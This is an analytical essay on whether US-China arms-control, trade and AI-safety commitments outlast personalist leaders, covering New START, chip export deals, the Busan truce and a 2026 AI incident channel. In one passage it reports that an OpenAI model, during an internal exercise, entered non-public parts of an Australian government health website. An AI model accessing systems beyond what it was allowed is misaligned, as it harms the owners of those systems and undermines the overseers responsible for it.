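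On 21 February 2023, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but not withdrawing. The treaty contains no right to suspend. Russia's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of a material breach and argued that American hostility over Ukraine amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes that second argument hard to win. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid. The United States withheld its twice-yearly data in March and its daily notifications in June, saying that it would reverse both steps if Russia complied again.

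Russia nevertheless promised to stay within the numerical limits. In September 2022 it had declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the maximum. The State Department later judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024, but without inspections nobody outside Russia could be sure.

Putin's decision looks more like retaliation for Western support for Ukraine than a change of mind about nuclear weapons, since he gave up the inspections but kept the caps. Tying an agreement to another dispute in this way can damage it even when both sides still want its main terms. Russia also had a military reason to keep American inspectors away, because Ukraine was attacking some of its bomber bases, though it was in that position because Putin had chosen to start the war.

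New START's five-year extension ran out on 5 February 2026, and the treaty didn't allow another. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep observing the limits voluntarily for a year, but didn't mention inspections. The Russian Foreign Ministry says it never received a formal reply. The Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026) reports that Trump told the New York Times in January, "If it expires, it expires," and added, "We'll just do a better agreement."

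American and Russian negotiators apparently came close to an informal understanding on New START in Abu Dhabi. A Carnegie Endowment news digest cites sources who cautioned that the draft still needed both presidents' approval. Albertson (2026), in *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*, writes that the treaty's last day began with a report that the two countries had agreed to act in good faith for six months while discussing an update. Later that day Trump called New START "badly negotiated" and said he wanted a new treaty. Negotiators for a personalist leader always run the risk that the leader will abandon what they negotiated, though Trump may never have agreed to this draft.

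His administration gave China as the reason. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that real arms control was impossible without China. This was more than a pretext, since Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had also said in 2023 that China's buildup would affect the limits the United States could accept with Russia. A different president might also have rejected another ten years of the same caps. But it is harder to see why China's arsenal ruled out one year of voluntary restraint, which the United States could have ended at any time.

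Both countries may have exercised that restraint anyway. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reported in late September that neither side showed signs of deploying extra warheads or launchers. Each side can count the other's launchers by satellite, but without inspections it can't easily tell how many warheads each missile carries.

### What the three leaders said in Shenzhen

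Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In a joint declaration, they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no date and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Reagan and Gorbachev had used the same sentence in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty. The five permanent members of the Security Council used it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The sentence is therefore weak evidence of what will follow.

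Trump said that the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss cutting nuclear weapons, but that giving them up was "not an easy thing to do". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that Xi called for countries to adhere to the NPT. He offered no limits of his own. Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Equal caps near current US and Russian levels would therefore not constrain China, and a proportional cut would lock in its disadvantage.

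At a news conference after the meeting, Putin acknowledged that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it. When a journalist asked whether the United States could be trusted to carry out agreements, he attributed American inconsistency partly to its complicated system of checks and balances and said he had no doubt that Trump was sincere, according to the transcript Ivanov published in *Владимир Путин*. Putin thought that agreements were worth having even if the parties didn't fully carry them out. That may be true of a declaration, but it is a poor basis for a limit that one side obeys while the other prepares to break it.

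### Commitments that personalist rulers kept

Putin's Russia stayed within New START's limits for years. The United States and Russia both met the February 2018 deadline for reductions, and in March 2020 Russia declared only 1,326 deployed warheads, according to Russia Matters' *Latest New START Numbers Show US, Russia Remain in Compliance* (2020). American inspectors visited Russian bases for most of that time, including after Putin annexed Crimea in 2014.

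A less demanding commitment lasted longer. Under a 1988 agreement, Moscow and Washington warn each other before launching long-range missiles, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. The Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 27 No. 09* reported that Russia said it would continue the warnings after suspending New START, and that American officials expected it to do so. A false alarm could kill both leaders, and giving a warning requires almost nothing of either country. An AI incident hotline would have some of the same appeal.

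Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev and Belarus's Alexander Lukashenko gave up the nuclear weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. Kazakhstan sent its last warheads to Russia in 1995, and Belarus did the same in 1996, after Lukashenko temporarily halted the transfers. Neither country has since tried to build nuclear weapons. However, Moscow controlled the launch codes and the United States helped pay for dismantling the missiles, so keeping the weapons would have been expensive and of doubtful use. Lukashenko has allowed Russia to station nuclear weapons in Belarus since 2023, but they remain under Russian control.

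In December 2003, Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to abandon his secret nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in exchange for better relations with the West. He let American and British experts remove his nuclear equipment and did not restart the nuclear programme. But after rebels overthrew him in 2011 with the help of NATO air strikes, the new government found chemical weapons that he had never declared. North Korea's government said that Libya had been tricked into disarming. A ruler who expects to stay in power for life may think it dangerous to give up his means of defence even if he trusts the leaders who sign the agreement, because he will probably outlast them in office.

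## Chips, tariffs and other bargains tied to AI

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, many of which the American company Nvidia designs. The stated aim is to slow China's progress in AI and military technology. The controls also matter for an AI safety agreement because supplying chips is one of the few rewards Washington could offer Beijing for accepting limits on AI, and cutting off the supply is one of the few ways to punish Beijing for breaking them.

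American officials used to reject Chinese attempts to bargain over export controls, but in 2025 the Trump administration began making such bargains. It told makers of chip-design software that they needed a licence to sell to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American companies. China processes most of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. The Commerce Department also reportedly held back other controls during tariff talks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

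### Selling access to chips

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within US export limits. The administration restricted it anyway in the spring of 2025, then approved it for sale in August on condition that the US government receive 15 percent of the proceeds. AMD got the same terms for one of its chips. Some former officials objected that the government was trading national security decisions for money or trade concessions.

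In December 2025 Trump announced a similar arrangement for the H200, then Nvidia's second-best AI chip, and raised the government's share to 25 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the chips, which are made in Taiwan, must enter the United States for testing by an independent laboratory before going on to China. The government collects its share as a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would deny licences for such chips and required them to review applications case by case.

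The chips are routed through the United States so that the administration can say it is taxing imports. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the main export-control law forbids fees in connection with licence applications. But the tariff exempts most chips for American use, so it falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. The Congressional Research Service treats the arrangement's legality as an open question, while Lawfare (2026) argues that it is plainly illegal. Nvidia has little reason to sue, because if it won, the government could refuse the licences.

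Congress could also intervene. In December 2025 the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee introduced a bill requiring the administration to notify lawmakers of AI chip sales to adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, has called the H200 sales "dangerous", and his party has since won control of Congress. If chips were China's reward for keeping an AI agreement, Beijing would have to worry about judges and legislators as well as the president.

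So far, though, China has been the more reluctant party. Shortly before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. None had shipped by the end of the summit, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed* attributes this to Communist Party restrictions on purchases. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had already said China was rejecting the chip.

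China had responded similarly to the H20, raising security concerns after Washington approved it. Beijing wants its own chip industry, and it has reportedly pressed for access to advanced memory, which Chinese companies need to build competitive AI chips. It may therefore see H200s as a weak reward for accepting limits on AI. It would probably value chipmaking equipment more, but that would be riskier to give. Washington can stop shipping chips after a breach, whereas China would keep the equipment, even if it struggled to get spare parts.

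On 16 November 2026, as Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been using data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train their models on chips they couldn't import. The new rule requires companies in Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for US licences for the most advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). Data centres anywhere will also need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026).

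The timing looks like a bargaining tactic, and The Straits Times notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before meeting Xi. But the Commerce Department was also responding to reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over sales of Nvidia chips abroad. Trump also had a personal stake in Nvidia, which The Straits Times reported had grown to as much as $62 million. Beijing can't easily tell which American controls are lasting security measures and which it could get lifted in exchange for concessions.

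### The Busan truce

Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, three weeks after China announced sweeping new controls on rare-earth exports. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the American account of the terms. China would:

- suspend the new rare-earth controls and issue general licences for exports to American users
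- buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025, and 25 million in each of the next three years
- suspend its retaliatory tariffs and end its investigations of American chip companies.

The United States would cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and leave higher ones suspended. The same package, which also covered soybeans, would suspend for a year a US rule extending export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. The rule was meant to close a gap that let a blacklisted company move its business into a firm that wasn't on the list. After Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020, Honor went back to buying American technology.

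The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but on 23 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension. China confirmed the details for its side on 9 November. According to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), China kept a 24 percent tariff suspended until 10 January 2027 but left a 10 percent tariff in place. It also extended its waivers of export controls on certain minerals and its suspension of measures against 27 American companies.

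In February 2026 the US Supreme Court undid part of the bargain by ruling that the emergency law Trump had used for many of his tariffs did not authorise them. His administration has said it will replace them with tariffs under Section 301, a law on unfair foreign trade practices. China responded that it would adjust its own tariffs depending on what Washington did.

The ruling shows a problem with using trade to secure an AI agreement. If China had accepted limits on AI in exchange for relief from those tariffs, the court would have given it that relief whether or not it kept to the limits. China would then have had less reason to comply, even though neither leader had changed his mind.

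### Which promises the two governments kept

The two governments disagree about who has complied, partly because they describe the promises differently.

| Promise | American position | Chinese position or other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China buys 25 million tonnes of soybeans in 2026 | China is complying | Purchases were close to the target in November |
| China buys $17 billion a year of other farm goods | China is falling short | Beijing never formally confirmed the figure |
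| China frees up rare-earth exports | China is falling short | Beijing has extended its waivers, but in May exports were about half their earlier level |
| China buys 200 Boeing aircraft | Trump expects it to buy more | One firm order for 50, which may or may not count |
| The United States supplies aircraft engines and parts | Long-term maintenance was not in the deal | China's Commerce Ministry lists engines and parts among the terms |

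China's pledge to buy soybeans is the clearest success. *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying* (Good, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Washington had concluded China was keeping it. Bessent had said the same in September, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

But China had stopped buying American soybeans in 2025 after Trump raised tariffs, so much of this compliance consists of resuming purchases. The target for 2025 has also become vaguer. The White House originally said China would buy 12 million tonnes in the last two months of the year, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the same pledge as covering the marketing year, which ends in August.

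American soybean exports to China fell by 33 percent, to 14.5 million tonnes, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Sales have since picked up, but two branches of the US Department of Agriculture give different figures for the new season. *China Drives 80% Jump in U.S. Soybean Export Commitments* (Good, 2026) reports commitments of 17.2 million tonnes by 12 November. *US Soybean Exports Gain Ground as Wheat Sales Lag* (Good, 2026) gives 10.6 million two weeks later.

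The pledge on other farm goods comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), published after the May summit. The Philadelphia Inquirer's figures imply that American farm exports to China, excluding soybeans, fell from about $20 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2025. To meet the pledge, China would have had to more than triple its purchases.

Instead, they were heading for a seven-year low in November. Good (2026), in *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful*, cites Bloomberg's finding that it was unclear what the $17 billion covered or when the count began. Beijing also says further purchases depend on tariff cuts that the two sides agreed to in September but had not finished negotiating. Even a formal concession can achieve little. China renewed the permits of hundreds of American beef plants in May, but high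 American prices and weak Chinese demand kept shipments low.

The aircraft deal nearly collapsed over whether it included engine parts and servicing. China wanted a guaranteed long-term supply of both because it feared that Washington could cut them off later. The White House replied that maintenance after the sale was not part of the agreement, according to *Boeing's 200-Jet China Order Reportedly 'Falling Apart' In Standoff Over Engine Parts* (2026). But China's Commerce Ministry had listed American engines and parts among the summit's results, as Supply Chain Dive (2026) reported in May.

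On 24 November, Xiamen Airlines ordered 50 Boeing 737 MAX jets at a list price of about $7.4 billion. Analysts at the bank Jefferies understood this to be the first firm order from the 200-jet pledge, but neither Boeing nor the airline's parent company would confirm this, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China Southern orders 50 jets in Boeing’s biggest China deal* (2026). Trump had said the day before that he expected China to buy 250 more, which Chinese officials haven't confirmed. Trump can announce the sale now, but Boeing will deliver the 50 jets between 2031 and 2034, under his successors.

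The most successful pledge specifies a tonnage of one product, while the least successful specifies a dollar figure that one government published and the other never confirmed. In an AI safety agreement, both sides would need to publish the same text, with a defined unit and a start date. If each side only promised to limit "dangerous" training runs, that would invite the same argument as the $17 billion figure, with much more at stake.

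### Hacking sanctions and arms for Taiwan

In December 2025 the administration paused plans to sanction China over the Salt Typhoon intrusions because officials feared damaging the trade deal, CSIS reports. Salt Typhoon is the American name for a group of hackers linked to China who broke into US telecommunications networks and may have exposed nearly every American's phone data.

Advocates of linkage can take some encouragement from this, because officials valued a trade deal enough not to risk it by punishing China's misconduct. But if the same deal were tied to an AI agreement, officials who found evidence of secret Chinese AI training might also hesitate to act on it. Linkage deters cheating only if the victim is willing to cut off cooperation on both issues, and a victim that can't bear to lose the trade may do nothing.

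Trump has also called American arms sales to Taiwan a "negotiating chip". This departs from the Reagan administration's 1982 assurance to Taiwan that it had not agreed to consult Beijing on such sales. Taiwan makes the chips that both countries want, but it is not a party to the talks between Trump and Xi. If Trump gave China a concession on Taiwan in return for limits on AI, much of the burden would fall on Taiwan. A later president or Congress might reverse the concession for reasons unrelated to AI, and China could then treat the whole bargain as broken.

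### Keeping chips out of the AI talks

On 20 September 2026, by contrast, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries notify each other of serious AI incidents. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks did not cover controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than anything else, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

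China agreed anyway, and by 28 September it had confirmed a communication channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue by the end of November, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). This is good evidence that Beijing doesn't demand chips for every step on AI safety. It is weaker evidence about steps that require bigger concessions, since an incident channel doesn't limit anyone's AI programme.

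The separation was also incomplete. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated over AI and tariffs at the same meetings, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the AI channel in a statement that also covered tariffs, coal and flights. Keeping the issues separate also depends partly on Trump. After the May summit, Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip controls, but Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about the H200 chip.

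The chip rule of 16 November tested the arrangement within two months. China promised "necessary measures" in response. The Shenzhen summit still went ahead three days later, and both leaders spoke warmly. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) nevertheless expected the curbs and the unfinished tariff deal to strain relations. If the rule had been part of the same bargain as the AI channel, China could have called it a breach and stopped using the channel.

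### Whether linkage would make a transactional leader stay

An AI safety agreement mainly prevents certain disasters, which a leader can't easily take credit for. Linking the agreement to aircraft orders or lower tariffs would give him something to announce. It would also give soybean farmers and Boeing's workers a reason to object if he walked away, although few of them care about AI training. For a transactional leader, those benefits might matter more than any argument about risk.

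Historical research supports part of this case. In a 2012 study, the political scientist Paul Poast examined European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. He included talks that failed, because signed treaties alone can't show whether linkage made agreement more likely. Comparing similar negotiations, he found that offering trade concessions substantially raised the chance of an alliance.

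Poast then looked at whether linked agreements last by studying alliances with buffer states, which lie between rival powers and are therefore tempting to invade or abandon. Partners were less likely to break alliances that contained trade provisions, and the buffer states in them suffered fewer invasions. But governments may have offered trade to the allies they already valued most, and comparing similar cases can only partly correct for that. The treaties also joined friends against a common enemy, whereas an AI agreement would join two rivals that each fear the other will get ahead.

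Christina Davis, another political scientist, studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade between 1970 and 1999. Farm lobbies in Japan and Europe strongly opposed opening their markets. Linking agriculture to industrial goods brought in manufacturers who stood to gain from a deal and could press their governments to accept it. Davis found that linkage worked best when a formal negotiating round tied the issues together, so that governments couldn't easily accept one part and reject the rest.

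The bargains between Trump and Xi have no such structure. China has bought the soybeans but postponed buying the wheat, and the Board of Trade handles only goods that neither government considers sensitive, which excludes advanced chips. Davis's findings therefore offer little support for linking AI to a loose collection of summit promises.

In later work, Davis examined Britain's alliance with Japan, which began in 1902 out of a shared fear of Russia. As that fear faded, Japan gave Britain favourable tariff terms in 1911, partly to keep British support for the alliance. The Washington conference, which also produced the naval limits, replaced the alliance with a looser pact, and the alliance formally ended in 1923. Trade may have prolonged the alliance after its original purpose weakened, but it couldn't sustain it indefinitely.

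There is a strong case for keeping an incident channel separate from trade deals. Neither side needs a trade reward to stay in it, and linking the two would make the channel depend on a trade truce that now runs for only two months at a time.

A binding limit on training would require each government to give up something valuable and might not survive without an outside reward. Chips are the obvious reward for China, but China would also need them to break the limit, and each shipment would shorten the time it needed to do so. Tariff cuts or a guaranteed supply of aircraft parts wouldn't create that problem, but China already doubts that the United States would keep supplying the parts.

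## What happened to AI agreements when leaders changed, 2023 to 2026

Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after governments issued their first major joint declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. That handover is the closest thing to a test of whether AI safety agreements outlast the leaders who make them. The test is limited because China kept the same leader throughout, and because none of Biden's agreements with other governments in the five cases below was legally binding, so Trump could ignore them.

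### What Trump inherited

Biden left five main international commitments or contacts on AI safety:

- In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on the risks. Both the United States and China joined.
- American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks.
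- In the Seoul Declaration, a week later, ten countries and the European Union promised closer cooperation, including between their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. China did not join.
- In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".
- The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work the same month, two weeks after Trump won the election. It had ten members, again without China.

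| Commitment | After January 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Summits continued, but without "safety" in their names | Mostly ignored by Washington |
| Geneva talks | No second round, then a new dialogue in 2026 | Lapsed, later replaced |
| Seoul Declaration | Washington stopped promoting it, but the institutes kept cooperating | Partly continued |
| Biden-Xi nuclear statement | Neither side has repudiated it, and the reported summit results don't repeat it | Left standing |
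| Network of institutes | New name, with the United States still a member | Renamed and continued |

Trump never formally withdrew from any of these agreements. The clearest break came at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where the United States refused to sign a statement that China and dozens of other countries supported. Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. A year later, the administration joined a vaguer declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi. A leader's refusal to sign one text therefore doesn't reliably predict whether he will sign the next, especially if the next commits him to less.

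The network of institutes survived best. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to test models and guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. That December the network dropped "safety" from its name too, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. When Trump announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, the network was not among them.

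Its members exchange methods for testing models, which is useful to any government that buys or regulates AI, and few voters have heard of it. The new name let the administration continue the work without endorsing its predecessor's cause. The change may have left other governments worse off, since a body devoted to measurement has less reason to warn that a model is too dangerous to release.

### Was it Trump?

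Within a year of the Seoul Declaration, six of the ten countries behind it had changed leaders: Britain, Japan, the United States, Canada, South Korea and Germany. All but Germany belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and all five members stayed in it. South Korea stayed even though its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, was removed from office for declaring martial law. A change of leader alone evidently doesn't end this kind of cooperation.

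Britain is the most useful comparison, because a new party had taken power there too. Keir Starmer's Labour government kept the AI Safety Institute that its Conservative predecessor had founded, but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Like Trump, it also refused to sign the Paris statement. Starmer is neither a personalist nor an especially transactional leader, but he had reasons to stay close to Washington, so Britain's choices were not fully independent of Trump's.

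The failure to continue the Geneva talks can't be blamed on Trump alone, since Biden held no second round in his remaining eight months in office. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) attribute part of the problem to the choice of delegates. The United States sent technical experts led by a White House adviser, Tarun Chhabra, and a State Department official, Seth Center. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

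The nuclear statement's survival is weak evidence that AI agreements can outlast a change of leaders. It required neither government to do anything new, and neither can inspect the other's command system to check whether the promise is being kept. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two sides negotiated only when and where to make the announcement. Each already thought keeping humans in charge was in its own interest.

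Across the five cases, the change of president mattered most where a commitment depended on the continued interest of senior politicians. Commitments that gave civil servants regular work to do together survived with only a change of name.

### Why the talks came back

Trump's administration restarted the dialogue with China after AI became more capable. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could repair their systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

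Chinese officials at first suspected American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. Lizzi Lee, a specialist on the Chinese economy, describes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* how that scepticism gave way to concern that American companies might develop powerful hacking tools, deny China access to them, and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. In the repeated game, the payoff from having no agreement had fallen for both governments, and both could recognise this without a change of leader.

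At their summit in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, Trump and Xi discussed AI but signed no agreement on it, although some websites later reported one. Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a future protocol on best practices to keep the most capable models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed only that the two countries would hold an intergovernmental dialogue. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals of any kind at the summit.

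Each side suspected the other's motives for talking. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports Bessent's view that there would be no AI discussions if China were in the lead. He wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". In June he called China getting ahead the biggest AI risk for the United States (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In July, Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

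These remarks are partly for domestic audiences, but they point to a weakness that doesn't depend on who is president. If Bessent meant what he said, American interest in the dialogue depends on keeping a lead. A Chinese breakthrough could end that interest as surely as an election could, and would do so when an incident channel was especially valuable.

### What the two governments announced in Washington

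On 20 September, four days before Xi arrived at the White House, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that China's state news agency said only that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed issues "relating to AI". When Stanciuc wrote about the proposal the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

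Xi was warmer about AI cooperation in public. Stan (2026) reports in *'Always under human control'* that Xi said at the summit that people must keep AI "always under human control", and that the Chinese summary of his talks with Trump included a proposal to continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. But the leaders did not reach a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

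The US and Chinese governments issued separate statements, which the press reported on 26 September. Both said that the two countries would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. The statement did say that the two countries' armed forces would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications. The report mentions no such memorandum for the AI channel.

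The two governments used different names for the subject. The White House said that the leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes "super intelligence" as Trump's preferred label. China's Foreign Ministry nevertheless announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A government that wanted to keep an embarrassing accident quiet could later argue that the channel didn't cover it because the model involved was nowhere near superintelligent.

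Bessent then added to the confusion in an Axios interview, which Brown (2026) described on 3 October in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. He said he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree, but both governments had announced one a week before the article appeared. He may have recorded the interview before the summit, or the two sides may have announced the process before working out what it was.

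### An incident channel with no public rules

Bessent gave the fullest official account of the channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two governments were setting up a direct line so either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. In the wider dialogue, they expected to compare how they review advanced models before deployment and how they keep people responsible for overseeing those models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Bessent told Axios that his earlier talks with He had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks.

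China's public summary did not list those work areas. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly:

- who would staff the channel
- which incidents would require an alert
- what either side should do after receiving one.

In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website that holds health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Had the website been Chinese, it is unclear whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing, because no threshold has been set. A Chinese official who discovered the intrusion first might reasonably have suspected American intelligence.

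Bessent told Axios of a case in the other direction, in which Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He thought this had helped persuade Beijing that the technology was powerful. With a channel that covered only warnings about each government's own models, Beijing would have had nothing to report to Washington, and Washington would have had no clear duty to tell Beijing what an American company had received.

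Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could misread a technical accident as an attack. By comparison, the 1988 missile agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of a launch, including the launch and impact areas. A missile launch is easy to define, and the government carrying it out knows about it in advance. But companies run most advanced AI, and they may discover an incident weeks later or decide it wasn't serious.

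It is also unclear which officials would handle communication between the two governments. Bessent and He are both economic policymakers, and the American body that tests advanced models is part of the Commerce Department, not Bessent's Treasury. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the seven members of the Communist Party's top committee, to the first meeting. Someone that close to Xi could get decisions made. But a channel that depends on the leaders' trusted men may stop working when one of them falls from favour, unless an agency has taken over its routine work.

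Bessent gave this worry a concrete basis when he introduced the dialogue, because he tied it to Trump personally. He said that his officials had begun it "at President Trump's direction" (quoted in Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026), and that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between their countries (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). He also credited the two leaders with a friendship "built on mutual respect" (Shi and Liu, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, 2026). These compliments probably helped the talks, but they would give a future president who disliked Trump little reason to keep the result.

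Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, however, told the Associated Press that the September package's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an attempt to make US-China stability "more durable and institutionalized". That is a fair reading of the intention, but the AI channel hardly exists as an institution yet. More than six weeks after the two countries announced it, Bessent was still describing it as something they were setting up.

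### Shenzhen, and Miami still to come

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. According to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), Trump opposed global AI regulation, saying it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi also urged the two countries to address AI security risks together.

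These positions differ more in tone than in substance. A president can reject worldwide rules and still want a private channel to Beijing, and bilateral deals suit a transactional leader because he doesn't have to share control of them. Still, his remarks make it hard to imagine him accepting an agreement with many members who could criticise an exit. They also fit his refusal to slow American development, on the grounds that doing so would help China catch up. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland in September.

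Trump's administration has been less consistent than he has. When Axios asked Bessent about AI executives who feared losing control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." He added that government reviews of models were voluntary but that the government reserved the right to intervene. Chinese negotiators would have to guess whether Bessent's remark was official policy or an offhand comment, and whether Trump agreed with it.

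Unlike these accounts, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a new agreement in Shenzhen. A financial news aggregator's headline, without published terms, is not enough to establish that the leaders made any commitment beyond September's.

It is not publicly known whether the dialogue due in November took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and they could later count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as that dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting at his golf club near Miami. NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), from the committee that hosted Bessent's speech, lists that meeting as the next step. The leaders could agree on the missing rules there. But a fourth meeting in eight months would show how much the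 process still depends on their attention, and they are unlikely to meet as often once one of them has left office.

### A modest exchange or a larger deal

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want to keep the dialogue small. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models and control the risks, but they would not negotiate. The first topics would be cyberattacks, errors that could cripple critical infrastructure, and help with building biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, because each side adopts a safeguard when it sees the need for it, whatever the other side does.

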